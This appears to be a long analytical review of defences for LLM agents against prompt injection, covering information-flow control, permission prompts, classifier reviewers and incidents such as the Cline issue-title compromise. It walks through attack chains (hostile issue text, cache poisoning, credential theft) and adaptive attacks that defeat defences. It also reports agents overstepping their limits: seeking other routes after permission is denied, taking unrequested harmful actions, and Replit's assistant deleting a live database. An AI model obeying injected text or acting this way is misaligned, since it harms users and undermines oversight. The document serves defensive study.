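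Most of FIDES's failures with GPT-4o were by design. Many banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for example to pay the bill it contains. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the transfer. The right action depends on what the agent reads in about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. FIDES scored lower than the ordinary agent with policy checks only on travel, where the policy permits most tools in an untrusted context and hiding text only confused GPT-4o. FIDES's travel score rose from 41% with GPT-4o to 68% with o1.

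CaMeL's results vary more. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the figures from the CaMeL paper. With OpenAI's o4-mini-high, CaMeL's task completion ranged from 62.5% in banking to 81.4% in office work, and one of 963 attacks succeeded. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, no attack succeeded, and CaMeL completed about half the tasks in three environments but only 1.4% in travel. The travel result looks more like a mismatch between Gemini 2.5 Pro and CaMeL's way of working than a general drawback of flow control.

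Other teams have got worse results from CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 attack-free tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own system. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL with its policies on completed 18 of 48 banking runs, or 37.5%, the same rate as the checked ordinary agent in Costa and colleagues' tests. Randori, the rival system in that paper, completed roughly twice as many with its own checks always on. Both papers promote a competitor, so their runs may not show CaMeL at its best, but they agree that its security holds and that this security leaves more tasks unfinished.

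Protection doesn't have to reduce task success. *Environment Steering* (2026) tested data-flow policies on AgentDojo with five models and found that average task success rose by 12.7% while attack success fell by 23.7%. Task success didn't rise for Kimi K2.5, which was already nearly perfect without protection. The policies cut successful attacks on it to zero but also blocked some safe actions, so they may reduce task success most for models that already do well without them.

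AgentDojo's tasks are also short. CaMeL's plans for them average about five tool calls and four branches (points where the program chooses between steps). *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a whole desktop, where its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches. A planner that isn't allowed to see the data has to anticipate whatever might appear on the screen.

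### What developers can use in 2026

Microsoft and GitHub have started to put labels into real products. GitHub's MCP server can now label the data it returns, if the operator switches the feature on. It labels files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. These labels are enough to stop the attack on contoso/core, but they are crude. If an employee pastes a customer's email into a private issue, the server labels that text as trusted.

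GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, has an experimental setting that keeps one label for the agent's whole context and checks it before each tool call. So far it enforces policies only for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server, so it doesn't cover an email tool that a user adds from another server.

The Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, includes an experimental Python version of FIDES. Microsoft's documentation gives the example of an agent that sorts incoming issues. An attacker files a plausible bug report with a footer claiming that a maintainer has authorised the agent to read .env, a file that often holds passwords and keys, and post its contents as a reply. The agent may be fooled into reading the file. But the file is labelled private and the comment tool accepts only public data, so the framework blocks the comment or requires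 a person to approve it. If the attacker had instead told the agent to overwrite a file, the framework would have blocked the change because the context was untrusted.

Only the "private" label on the file prevents the leak in this walkthrough. If a developer forgets to label a tool's output, the framework treats it as untrusted and public. Microsoft calls this default secure, and it is for tools that reject untrusted data, but it doesn't protect secrets. An unlabelled password counts as public, so the comment tool would apparently accept it. Developers can first run the framework in a mode that records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. This shows them where the policies are too strict, but it doesn't reveal secrets they forgot to label.

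### Typed capabilities

TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues, moves the check earlier. It makes the agent write its actions as a program in the language Scala, and a compiler rejects any unsafe program before it runs. Odersky and colleagues use "capability" more narrowly than is usual in this subject, to mean an object in a program that grants access to something, such as a file or a network connection. The compiler records in each function's type which of these objects the function can use.

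TACIT wraps secret data in a container called Classified. The agent can apply a function to the contents only if the function's type shows that it uses no capabilities. For example, the compiler accepts a program that counts the words in a secret contract, and the count stays in the container. A program that tries to write the contract to an outside file doesn't compile. When the agent prints a classified value, it sees only asterisks, while the user sees the real text on a separate channel. If a model needs to read the text, TACIT sends it to a second model that the operator trusts.

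Odersky and colleagues argue that a sandbox can't offer this protection. If an agent has permission to read a private file and to call a model in the cloud, a sandbox would allow both, and the agent could leak the file by sending its contents to the model. They also criticise CaMeL for losing track of labels once a value enters a model's conversation as ordinary text. This can't happen in TACIT because the agent never holds the plain text.

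They tested TACIT on a software project with a folder of secrets, using 120 combinations of tasks and injections and 11 prompts in which the user directly tried to extract the secrets. With the container on, no secret reached either model's output. With it off, Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted all the injections but leaked secrets in response to two of the direct prompts, and MiniMax M2.5 leaked them in three injection cases and in response to eight direct prompts. The compiler is supposed to make such leaks impossible, so the perfect score mostly confirms that it works. The more useful finding is that the restrictions didn't hinder the agents' work. Sonnet completed 99.2% of its tasks with the container and 83.3% without it, although the team suspects the second figure is low partly because Sonnet ran out of time.

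On AgentDojo, TACIT let through one of 963 attacks with o4-mini-high and none with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The successful attack had planted praise for one hotel in another hotel's reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, which the policy allows. Odersky and colleagues call TACIT's task completion comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini-high TACIT completed far less of the office work, 52.9% compared with CaMeL's 81.4%.

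The guarantee covers only the Scala program. If the agent starts an outside command, TACIT can check only whether the command is on an approved list, and Odersky and colleagues recommend also using a sandbox. An agent could also leak a secret bit by bit by varying how long its programs take to run.

### What labels cost and what they miss

The most obvious drawback is that labels spread. Microsoft acknowledges that once an untrusted issue enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly removes it. An agent that works all day in one session would soon be unable to do much. Hiding text in variables delays this, but it requires extra calls to a second model and leaves the main model to work from summaries.

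More precise rules would block less. In *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026) propose deciding which source may fill in which part of an action. In their example, a user asks an agent to extract tables from two PDFs and file one issue in a named repository. Text from the PDFs may go into the spreadsheets and the body of the issue, but only the user's request may supply the repository's name. Hidden text in a PDF therefore can't redirect the issue to an attacker's repository, and the agent can still finish the job after reading it. In a replay of 3,746 security-sensitive events from four benchmarks, their checker accepted no unsafe action. They haven't yet measured whether live attacks succeed or tested the checker against attackers who adapt to it.

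Somebody also has to write these labels and policies. To connect a new MCP server through Microsoft's experimental gateway, a developer has to describe the structure of each tool's output, write a function that calculates its labels, and write or choose a policy. Microsoft suggests a shortcut that uses descriptions many tools already include. For example, software could allow every call to a tool that only reads from a closed system, and let a tool that searches the open web receive only public data. TACIT requires about 1,000 lines of shared code, plus a few hundred for each new area of work. This work is manageable for a company with a fixed set of tools, but much less so for someone who adds a new tool every week.

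Sometimes neither a trusted nor an untrusted label works. *Environment Steering* also used a benchmark called AgentDyn, in which the same document contains the injection and the information the agent needs. The agent can't complete the task if the document is marked untrusted, but marking it trusted lets the attack in. *Environment Steering* instead used policies that examine the content itself. On another benchmark, it used a language model to spot dangerous arguments that simple patterns would miss, such as code containing API keys. This defense again relies on a model's judgment, which an attacker may be able to fool.

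False content is a deeper problem, because it can do harm without breaking any flow rule. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, describe an agent that reviews scientific papers. One submission states that leading experts regard it as the best work in the field, and the agent gives it a better review. The text contains no command, the agent calls only the tools it should, and no private data moves. Qu and colleagues call the missing property judgment integrity. If J(q, d) is the agent's decision on a request q after reading data d, then adding irrelevant text δ shouldn't change it:

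J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

They say CaMeL fully protects the agent's instructions and data flows but doesn't protect its judgment at all. No label could, since the agent has to read the paper to review it. How much this matters depends on the job. A shopping agent that believes planted reviews wastes some of its user's money, while one that approves loans or job applications could do serious harm through its permitted decisions alone.

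Qu and colleagues also point out that CaMeL and similar systems assume that tools aren't malicious. They cite an audit of 42,447 add-on skills for agents, which found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1% of them. A malicious tool's own code can read a password and send it away without making a call that the policy engine could check.

Labels also don't stop an agent from making a destructive mistake with data it is entitled to use. Both of Costa and colleagues' policies would have allowed Replit's coding assistant to delete the live database. Microsoft suggests that the software may always need to ask a person before using a tool whose description marks it as destructive.

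## The case for allowing the combination under supervision

A coding agent can hardly do its job without the capabilities that a ban would separate. To fix a bug, it reads a company's private code, looks up documentation that strangers wrote, and runs commands that can change files or reach the internet. Supporters of supervision would let it do all of this while a person approves its actions or a second model reviews them. Some also rely on the agent's own model to resist injected instructions, since the newest models rarely follow them.

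### What a ban costs

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes forbidding the lethal trifecta as useful for higher-risk work but warns that it may make agents less usable. In a post that Willison quotes, OpenAI's head of information security, Dane Stuckey, recommends Lockdown Mode to people at elevated risk but not to everyone, because it removes some functionality. Willison reports "enormous value" from running coding agents with few restrictions, although the danger worries him.

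People may also evade controls that get in their way. OpenAI warns that such controls can push users towards less governed tools. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, start in a mode that skips permission checks. About 62% of users have either used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

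These users already have the whole combination with little or no supervision. If they would switch off a ban but leave a check on, the check may prevent more harm. The argument is weaker for companies, which can lock their employees' settings.

Anthropic also reports that, among its Team and Enterprise customers, users of its automatic check submit about 25% more code changes than other users. Some of that gap may exist because the heaviest users were the first to adopt the check.

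### Approving every step

In manual mode, Claude Code may ask a developer for permission dozens or hundreds of times a day. Users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read plans more closely than commands, although they may also reject a plan just because they dislike the approach.

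Anthropic tested people's attention more directly. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

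The testers weren't working on their own code and had little at stake, so developers protecting their own systems would probably do better. The decline over a session is harder to dismiss because the setting stayed the same throughout, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found much higher refusal rates with plainer prompts. People from outside the software industry supervised an imaginary assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The assistant's tasks required 11 of these actions, and the other seven went beyond what anyone had asked, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked the unrequested ones 59.6% of the time. They also distinguished among the unrequested actions, with 88%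 allowing a call to the airport but only 21% allowing a public post about the user's travels. Still, about a third let the assistant read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

Yan's participants read "delete" or "send" in ordinary words, but a developer often sees a command whose effect isn't obvious. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains.

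Expertise doesn't seem to stop people from approving agents' actions without checking them closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Developers who knew about security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. Warning people about the risk may therefore not be enough, though the sample wasn't representative and the survey can't show why developers behaved this way.

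Refusing an action may not stop it either. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, notes that when a user denies permission, agents look for another way to reach their goal. A tired user then has to recognise the same action in a different form. The study also suggests that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver, so software shouldn't treat them as evidence that the user trusts the agent.

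### A second model as reviewer

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier model that reviews each tool call before it runs. The classifier is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer method or asks the user. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

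The classifier also checks whether a code upload is going to a public or private repository, and its designers intend it never to approve sending secrets outside. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. These rules resemble information-flow control policies, but a model interprets them, so the right wording could bypass them.

Auto mode became the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode on every plan from a later release. Anthropic's main evidence for the change was the tester study, in which auto mode would have blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous prompts (89.0%), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6% and still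 let the other 110 through.

Anthropic doesn't report how many different commands the vendor used. If there were only a few, the 89% depends on a handful of classifications repeated many times.

Auto mode also did better than manual approval in real use. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. The percentages cover only flagged sessions, and people chose their own mode, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap. In one case inside Anthropic, auto mode stopped an agent from publishing a report on a public code-sharing site after the agent had failed to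 upload it to an internal drive.

Deliberate attacks are harder to catch. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, which cut the miss rate from 12% to 7% on a test that included attacks Anthropic had never seen. The stronger classifier also missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught.

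*Measuring the Permission Gate* tested a different weakness, how auto mode handles requests where the user's goal is clear but the permitted scope isn't. Anthropic had reported that auto mode missed 17% of dangerous actions in real traffic. This independent test found a much higher miss rate, partly because auto mode doesn't check some file edits. The test cases were ambiguous by design, so the higher rate doesn't apply to ordinary work, but vague requests are common enough for the weakness to matter.

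The classifier's decisions also depend on its estimate of what the user wants. *Ajar* (2026) reports that auto mode allowed every action tested when the instruction for it was in the user's own message. That is reasonable for a tool meant to follow its user, but it offers little protection to someone who copies a stranger's instructions into the request.

### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's boldest claim about prompt injection is based on a test it paid Trajectory Labs to run, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as they stood on 17 July 2026, using 72 scenarios that it withheld from Anthropic and ran ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have led to an irreversible and harmful action, such as leaking sensitive data, committing financial fraud or phishing for credentials.

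Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 resisted every attempt when auto mode was on. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 5.83% of attempts when Codex's automatic reviewer was on. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer, which could change the result.

Auto mode contributed little to the zero success rate. With permission checks off and no other safeguards, attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to stop. Codex better shows how much a reviewer can add. Attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 19.03% of the time with full access and no reviewer, so the reviewer stopped roughly 70% of the attacks that fooled the model.

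A zero still has a margin of error. The 95% upper bound is the success rate p at which n independent attempts would all fail just 5% of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n:

- If all 720 attempts were independent, the bound is 3/720, or about 0.42%.
- If only the 72 scenarios were independent, the bound is 3/72, or about 4.2%.

The true bound is between the two. A model that detects a trick once will usually detect it again, so we learn less from ten runs of one scenario than from ten different scenarios, though we still learn something because a model's responses vary between runs. Combining the results for all three Claude models adds little, since the scenarios were the same 72 for each.

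These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be far lower. But both apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results, so nobody had tailored them to the newer models or to auto mode.

Other tests also suggest that strong models resist ordinary attacks well. Willison (2026) describes a public challenge in which about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an AI assistant running on Opus 4.6, trying to make it reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded. The assistant's instructions forbade it to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email, so it may have been safer than an assistant that has to act on the emails it receives.

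*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) collected 43 attacks hidden in text on GitHub and replayed them against five current models with simulated tools. Four of the models resisted all 43. About one in five attacks succeeded against the fifth, a small, fast model, which matters because companies often choose such models to save money. By the same rule, no successes in 43 attempts means the true success rate against the other four could still be as high as about 7%, and the paper ran each attack only once per model.

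Older models did worse. In *AutoRedClaw* (2026), 16.7% of 30 standard injections succeeded against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, and 23.3% succeeded against Codex with GPT-5.4. Claude Code resisted more of the injections but completed only 36.7% of its legitimate tasks during the attacks, compared with 70.0% for Codex.

### Attacks that adapt

Attacks tailored to a defence are a much harder test. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues used them to break most of the 12 defences they tried. Their programs generated attack wordings, recorded how the defended system reacted, and revised the ones that worked best. The team also ran a competition with over 500 human attackers.

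The defences included special instructions to the model, training on known attacks, and detectors that screen incoming text. Two of the instruction-based defences let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adapted ones. Adapted attacks also got past three of the four detectors more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts read like ordinary office policy, so a detector couldn't have caught them without also blocking a lot of legitimate text. In a comparison on selected cases, an automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers collectively succeeded in all.

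Nasr and colleagues didn't test auto mode, and models have become harder to fool since then. They also gave their attackers large computing budgets and, in the detector tests, showed them the detector's confidence score, which an outsider attacking Claude Code wouldn't see. But their results are a strong reason not to treat a low score on a fixed test as a security guarantee. Nicholas Carlini, who co-wrote the paper, also contributed to Anthropic's article on auto mode, so the company presumably knows about the problem.

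Some people at Anthropic were less cautious in public. Thariq Shihipar, for example, joked that the article should have been titled "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison (2026) replied on 8 August that he would love to believe it. He accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve one action after another, but pointed out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for independent confirmation and said he would put more effort into running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

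Less than three weeks later, security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack that got Opus 5 to run hostile code in auto mode. Willison adds that in a few runs auto mode blocked the agent's attempt to stop that code. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that the main version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and two versions of a variant worked in three of five and four of five.

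Rehberger warns that these samples are small, but three successes in five attempts still give a 95% range of roughly 15% to 95% for that attack, well above either bound from the Trajectory Labs test. The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured an average over a fixed set of attacks, while Rehberger looked for one that worked, as a real attacker would.

No independent test has yet reproduced the zero under comparable conditions. The public challenge and the GitHub replay support the claim that strong models resist ordinary attacks, but neither tested auto mode. The evidence still favours auto mode for a developer who would otherwise click through hundreds of prompts, but it doesn't show that auto mode can protect an agent against someone determined to steal from it.

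### Approving only a few consequential effects

Meta's exception to the Rule of Two lets an agent have all three properties under supervision, but it doesn't require a person to approve every command. A person could approve only the few actions that would do serious or lasting harm. OpenAI recommends this for changes to production systems, movements of sensitive data, and important financial or external actions. An approval is meant to make tolerable what OpenAI's guide calls the "maximum completed effect", which is the worst thing an agent can do before it reaches another independent decision.

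In the online shop, for example, an employee could let the support agent look up orders and draft replies freely, but would have to approve each refund. The approval prompt should give the amount and the recipient's name, since OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it changes and the destination. Information-flow labels could further reduce the number of prompts by limiting them to refunds that untrusted text had influenced.

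Nobody has shown that fewer prompts make people pay closer attention. Yan had a model approve eight of the 18 actions and send the other ten to the participant. The model escalated all seven actions that went beyond the assigned tasks, but participants blocked only 53.9% of them, slightly less than the 59.6% blocked by people who reviewed every action.

A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw about 11 prompts on average but blocked only about 40% of the unwanted actions. They chose "ask" for most of their rules, and when prompted about unwanted actions, they approved 67% of them. Writing a rule may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, although Yan's experiment can't establish the reason.

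Ten or eleven prompts in a few minutes is still a lot, and the actions were mild. The results might differ for a database administrator who sees one request a month to delete live customer records. Neither Yan's experiment nor Anthropic's tester study covers that case. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans is encouraging, but it is still largely an assumption that rare, consequential approvals improve safety.

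Software can make a bad approval less harmful by keeping the action reversible. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests CAPER, an automatic approver that judges commands by their consequences. The commands run inside a system that can roll back any that CAPER blocks. This works for changes to files, but nobody can retrieve an email or a stolen password once it has left the company. Developers seem to want such protection. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

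Choosing which actions need approval is also difficult. OpenAI points out that approving an outgoing message doesn't prevent disclosure by another route. If the support agent can load any web address, it can send customer records in a web request that an employee checking every email will never see. Frontier Model Forum warns that reviewing each output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel and influence one another.

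Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves, rather than rely on auto mode, before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. OpenAI says a reviewing model should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

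## Is untrusted content with write access dangerous by itself?

By its second step, the online shop's support agent read strangers' tickets and could change order records. A ban on combining untrusted content with write access would forbid that agent. The Agents Rule of Two would also stop it from running unsupervised, but only because the order database is a sensitive system. Access to that database gives the agent the last of Meta's three properties: untrustworthy inputs (A), the ability to change state or communicate (C), and sensitive access (B).

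The two rules differ on an agent with A and C but not B, which reads untrusted text and can change things but cannot reach anything sensitive. The pairwise ban forbids this agent, while Meta's rule allows it to run without human supervision.

### The dispute over "safe"

Meta expects little trouble from an agent that combines untrusted content with write access. It says an injection that reached the AC version of Email-Bot would have "no meaningful impact".

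Meta originally labeled this pair "safe". Willison (2025) objected two days after Meta published the rule, in *Prompt injection*, a feed of his posts on the subject. He also saw that the obvious fix, an exception for this pair, would make the rule less simple.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers access to any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. He said an agent without B may write and communicate freely, "but not with any systems that matter" for its user's security. His examples were an agent in a tight sandbox and one isolated from production. On this reading, Willison's counterexample cannot arise, because a write that does serious harm must have reached a system that mattered, which means the agent had B and was already breaking the rule.

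This is the best defence of Meta's position, and it fits the original diagram, which lists source code and production settings under B. But it makes B much harder to check, because a designer can't rely on a list of the agent's credentials and has to know where every write ends up and who relies on it. For example, a bot that edits a wiki from which engineers copy their server settings has B, while a bot with identical permissions that edits a wiki nobody reads does not.

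The defence also covers only harm to the agent's own user. Meta's research browser fills in forms on arbitrary websites from inside a sandbox. A hostile page could make it submit junk to hundreds of other sites, which would waste their owners' time without affecting anything the user cares about. Meta lists spam among the threats that its rule doesn't address, so "lower risk" is a more accurate label for this pair than "safe" was.

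### Immediate and delayed harm

Corrupted records are the easiest case for Ayzenberg because a redirected parcel or a false refund causes immediate harm, and most companies would already consider the database sensitive.

GitHub's *Under the hood*, which explains the security of GitHub's system for running agents, warns that an agent without any secrets could still flood a project with pointless issues and pull requests or post objectionable links. A pull request is a proposed change that takes effect only when a maintainer merges it. Each write does little damage, so limiting the number of writes removes most of the harm.

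Planted code does nothing until someone merges and runs it. It then has the permissions of whoever runs it, which may be far greater than the agent's. Other planted content can also take effect later if it is in something another system will trust, such as an agent's memory, a cache (files that software keeps for reuse), a configuration file or a documentation page. An agent that can edit its own configuration might give its next run more tools than its designer intended.

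Memory is particularly hard to clean because deleting a poisoned conversation also deletes whatever was useful in it (passage reposted by Willison, 2025).

A rule that applies to each session separately can miss the danger of these delayed writes. Suppose an agent reads public issues and saves notes about them, but has no access to private data. The next day, another session reads the notes, opens a private repository and posts comments. If the agent's designer treats the notes as trusted, the first session has only A and C, and the second has only B and C. Both sessions satisfy the rule, yet an attacker's text from a public issue can reach a session that has private data and can send it out.

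Meta's rule can catch this if the second designer counts the notes as untrustworthy, because the second session then has all three properties. To do that, the designer has to know who can write to the notes. The rule applies only to agents, so it doesn't help if an ordinary build script reads the notes next.

### A poisoned page in a documentation project

In June 2026, Microsoft's threat researchers described an attack on a bot in a fork (a separate copy) of a major open-source documentation project. The bot handled new issues, which any user could open. Its three tools let it search the repository, read a file and open a pull request.

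The attacker opened an issue that looked like a request for a diagnostic feature and listed steps for the bot to follow. The bot found the right page, added the attacker's code to it as an invisible image and proposed the change. If a maintainer or an automated process had merged it, the code would have run in visitors' browsers and sent the attacker the tokens that kept those visitors logged in.

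None of the three tools gave the bot access to a secret or a private system. Together, they let it read untrusted content and propose a change. Nothing checked the change between the model's decision and the pull request. Even a simple filter that rejected scripts in documentation pages might have caught it.

Microsoft's first recommendation in the same article is to apply the Agents Rule of Two. But the bot, as described, lacked access to sensitive systems, so the rule would apparently have allowed it. Ayzenberg could answer that a website where people log in is a sensitive system. The bot could only suggest changes to the website, however, and it is unclear from Meta's wording whether a suggestion counts as access.

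This case is limited evidence. Microsoft thinks the attacker was using the fork to test which attacks work, so the bot's loose permissions may not be typical of real projects. The harm to visitors was also hypothetical. Still, the case shows that an agent without secrets could carry an attack most of the way to a website's users.

### The Cline compromise

Cline is an open-source coding assistant that had recently celebrated five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a bot to triage new issues, using Claude Opus 4.5 inside GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated workflows. Security researcher Adnan Khan, writing as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, traced a path from this bot to Cline's users:

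1. The workflow copied the title of each new issue into the model's prompt, and the bot could run shell commands. Anyone with a GitHub account could therefore write a title that told the bot to install the attacker's software.
2. Every workflow in a GitHub repository can write to its cache, even if the workflow doesn't otherwise use caching. Existing entries can't be overwritten, but an attacker could crowd them out with junk and put altered files in their place.
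3. Cline's nightly release workflow loaded files from the same cache and held the credentials for publishing Cline. The altered files would run there and could steal the credentials.
4. The nightly credentials could also publish the main version of Cline, so the thief could send an update to ordinary users.

Khan demonstrated the start of this path in a copy of Cline's repository, where the bot ran his code in every attempt. He didn't attack Cline's real releases. Between 31 January and 3 February 2026, he saw suspicious failures in Cline's nightly workflow that matched the traces left by a cache-poisoning tool he had published. He inferred that someone had poisoned the cache, and called the triage bot the most obvious way in, though not a certain one.

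Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), confirms that the bot's workflow shared a cache with the nightly release workflow, which had access to the publishing credentials. It also confirms that on 17 February an unauthorised party used a compromised token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The release is therefore certain, and the bot's involvement is the most likely explanation for it. This is why the AI Incident Database's title, *Unknown Actor Reportedly Exploited Cline's Claude-Powered GitHub Issue-Triage Workflow*, includes "reportedly". A blog post by the security vendor grith, *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, presents the injected issue title's role as established fact.

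Slow and faulty responses made the incident worse. Khan reported the flaw on 1 January and got no substantive reply until he published it on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Staff believed they had finished because a management page showed no active tokens. The following day, an anonymous emailer told Khan that they still had working credentials.

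The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in that period, according to grith. It added only a command that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, without the user's consent. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) rates the severity as low. That rating reflects what the intruder chose to publish, but the same token could have published malware.

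The Hacker News (2026) blames a misconfiguration that gave Claude excessive permissions. The shell access was excessive, and Rizwan concedes that it amounted to giving every GitHub user a shell. But the bot's GitHub permissions looked modest, since it could read but not change the code and could write to issues. The dangerous write went to the cache, which didn't appear in those permissions.

Under a strict reading of Meta's rule, the bot had all three properties, because its workflow also contained the key that Cline used to pay for Claude. But the path to the publishing credentials didn't depend on that key. If Cline had kept the key out of the bot's reach, the bot would have looked like an AC agent working on public code, and an attacker could still have reached the credentials.

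Ayzenberg's definition arguably covers this case, because a cache used for releases is a system that matters. But a developer would have to understand the attack already to apply the definition correctly here. Cline's developers evidently didn't realise that the bot could reach the cache, and few developers would have listed it as part of the bot's sensitive access.

Separating the files that the triage bot could write from the files that the release workflow trusted would have broken the attack path most cleanly. Khan advised Cline to stop using caches in workflows with publishing credentials and to remove the triage bot's shell and file-editing tools. Cline has since stopped using those caches, removed the bot, and said that any future automation of this sort will be read-only and have no shell.

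### Staged writes

A read-only bot can't label an issue or propose a fix, so banning write access removes much of its usefulness. Staging is a compromise in which the agent only proposes a write and separate software decides whether to carry it out. GitHub's Agentic Workflows system includes a version called safe outputs. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026), a working draft dated 1 October, describes the design.

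Suppose the documentation bot had run on this system and received the same hostile issue. Its pull request would go through these steps:

1. The agent reads the issue with credentials that don't allow it to write to GitHub. It falls for the instructions, prepares the poisoned page and calls the tool for opening a pull request.
2. The tool doesn't contact GitHub's servers to make the change. It passes the request to a gateway program in a separate container, which checks the format and adds the request to a file.
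3. After the agent has finished, a separate job downloads the file. This job has permission to open pull requests, but the agent never has access to its credentials.
4. The job checks the request against settings that the workflow's author chose in advance. These determine which kinds of write the agent may request and how many, for example no more than three pull requests per run. Writing to a different repository requires explicit permission.
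5. The job removes suspicious links, commands and credentials from the text, adds a footer that identifies the workflow and run, and opens the pull request. If a request breaks a rule, the job rejects it.

The author can also switch on a preview mode, in which the job reports what it would have done without changing anything.

This design limits the damage without relying on the model to resist the attack. If the author has allowed only pull requests, a hijacked agent can't delete files from the live project or open hundreds of issues. The attacker can do harm only through a small number of permitted requests, each of which leaves a record.

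The poisoned page could still reach a reviewer. According to GitHub's specification, the cleaning step covers text fields such as titles, descriptions and comments, but the attacker's code was in a changed file. GitHub also acknowledges that an agent may produce content that seems legitimate but doesn't belong, and recommends monitoring and periodic review.

A reviewer who previews the finished page wouldn't see an invisible image, and one who reads the code might overlook a single bad line in a long change. The footer could help the attacker, because it attributes the change to the project's own workflow even though a stranger's issue determined what was in it. False information is even harder to catch, because a sentence that recommends an unsafe setting contains no suspicious code, so the reviewer has to know the subject. People may also stop looking closely after many routine approvals,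 as the testers who approved dangerous commands showed. If a project automatically tests every pull request, planted code may run before anyone reads it.

Staging covers only the writes that pass through it. In the Cline attack, code launched from the bot's shell would have written to the cache directly, without making a request that a later job could reject. GitHub therefore also runs the agent in a restricted container. The specification also defines four levels of trust for the memory that agents keep between runs, from "merged" down to "none", and assigns each level a separate branch. This separation is meant to prevent a run that handled a stranger's text from leaving notes that influence a run with more trusted material.

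### Which writes to forbid

The evidence supports a ban on some writes by agents that read untrusted content, but not on all of them. The right treatment depends on who or what will trust the result:

- A ban suits writes that take effect without another check and that a more privileged system will trust. These include caches and memory used by privileged jobs, the agent's own permissions, the workflow files that control a build pipeline, and bulk changes to production records. An unrestricted shell belongs here too if it can reach any of them.
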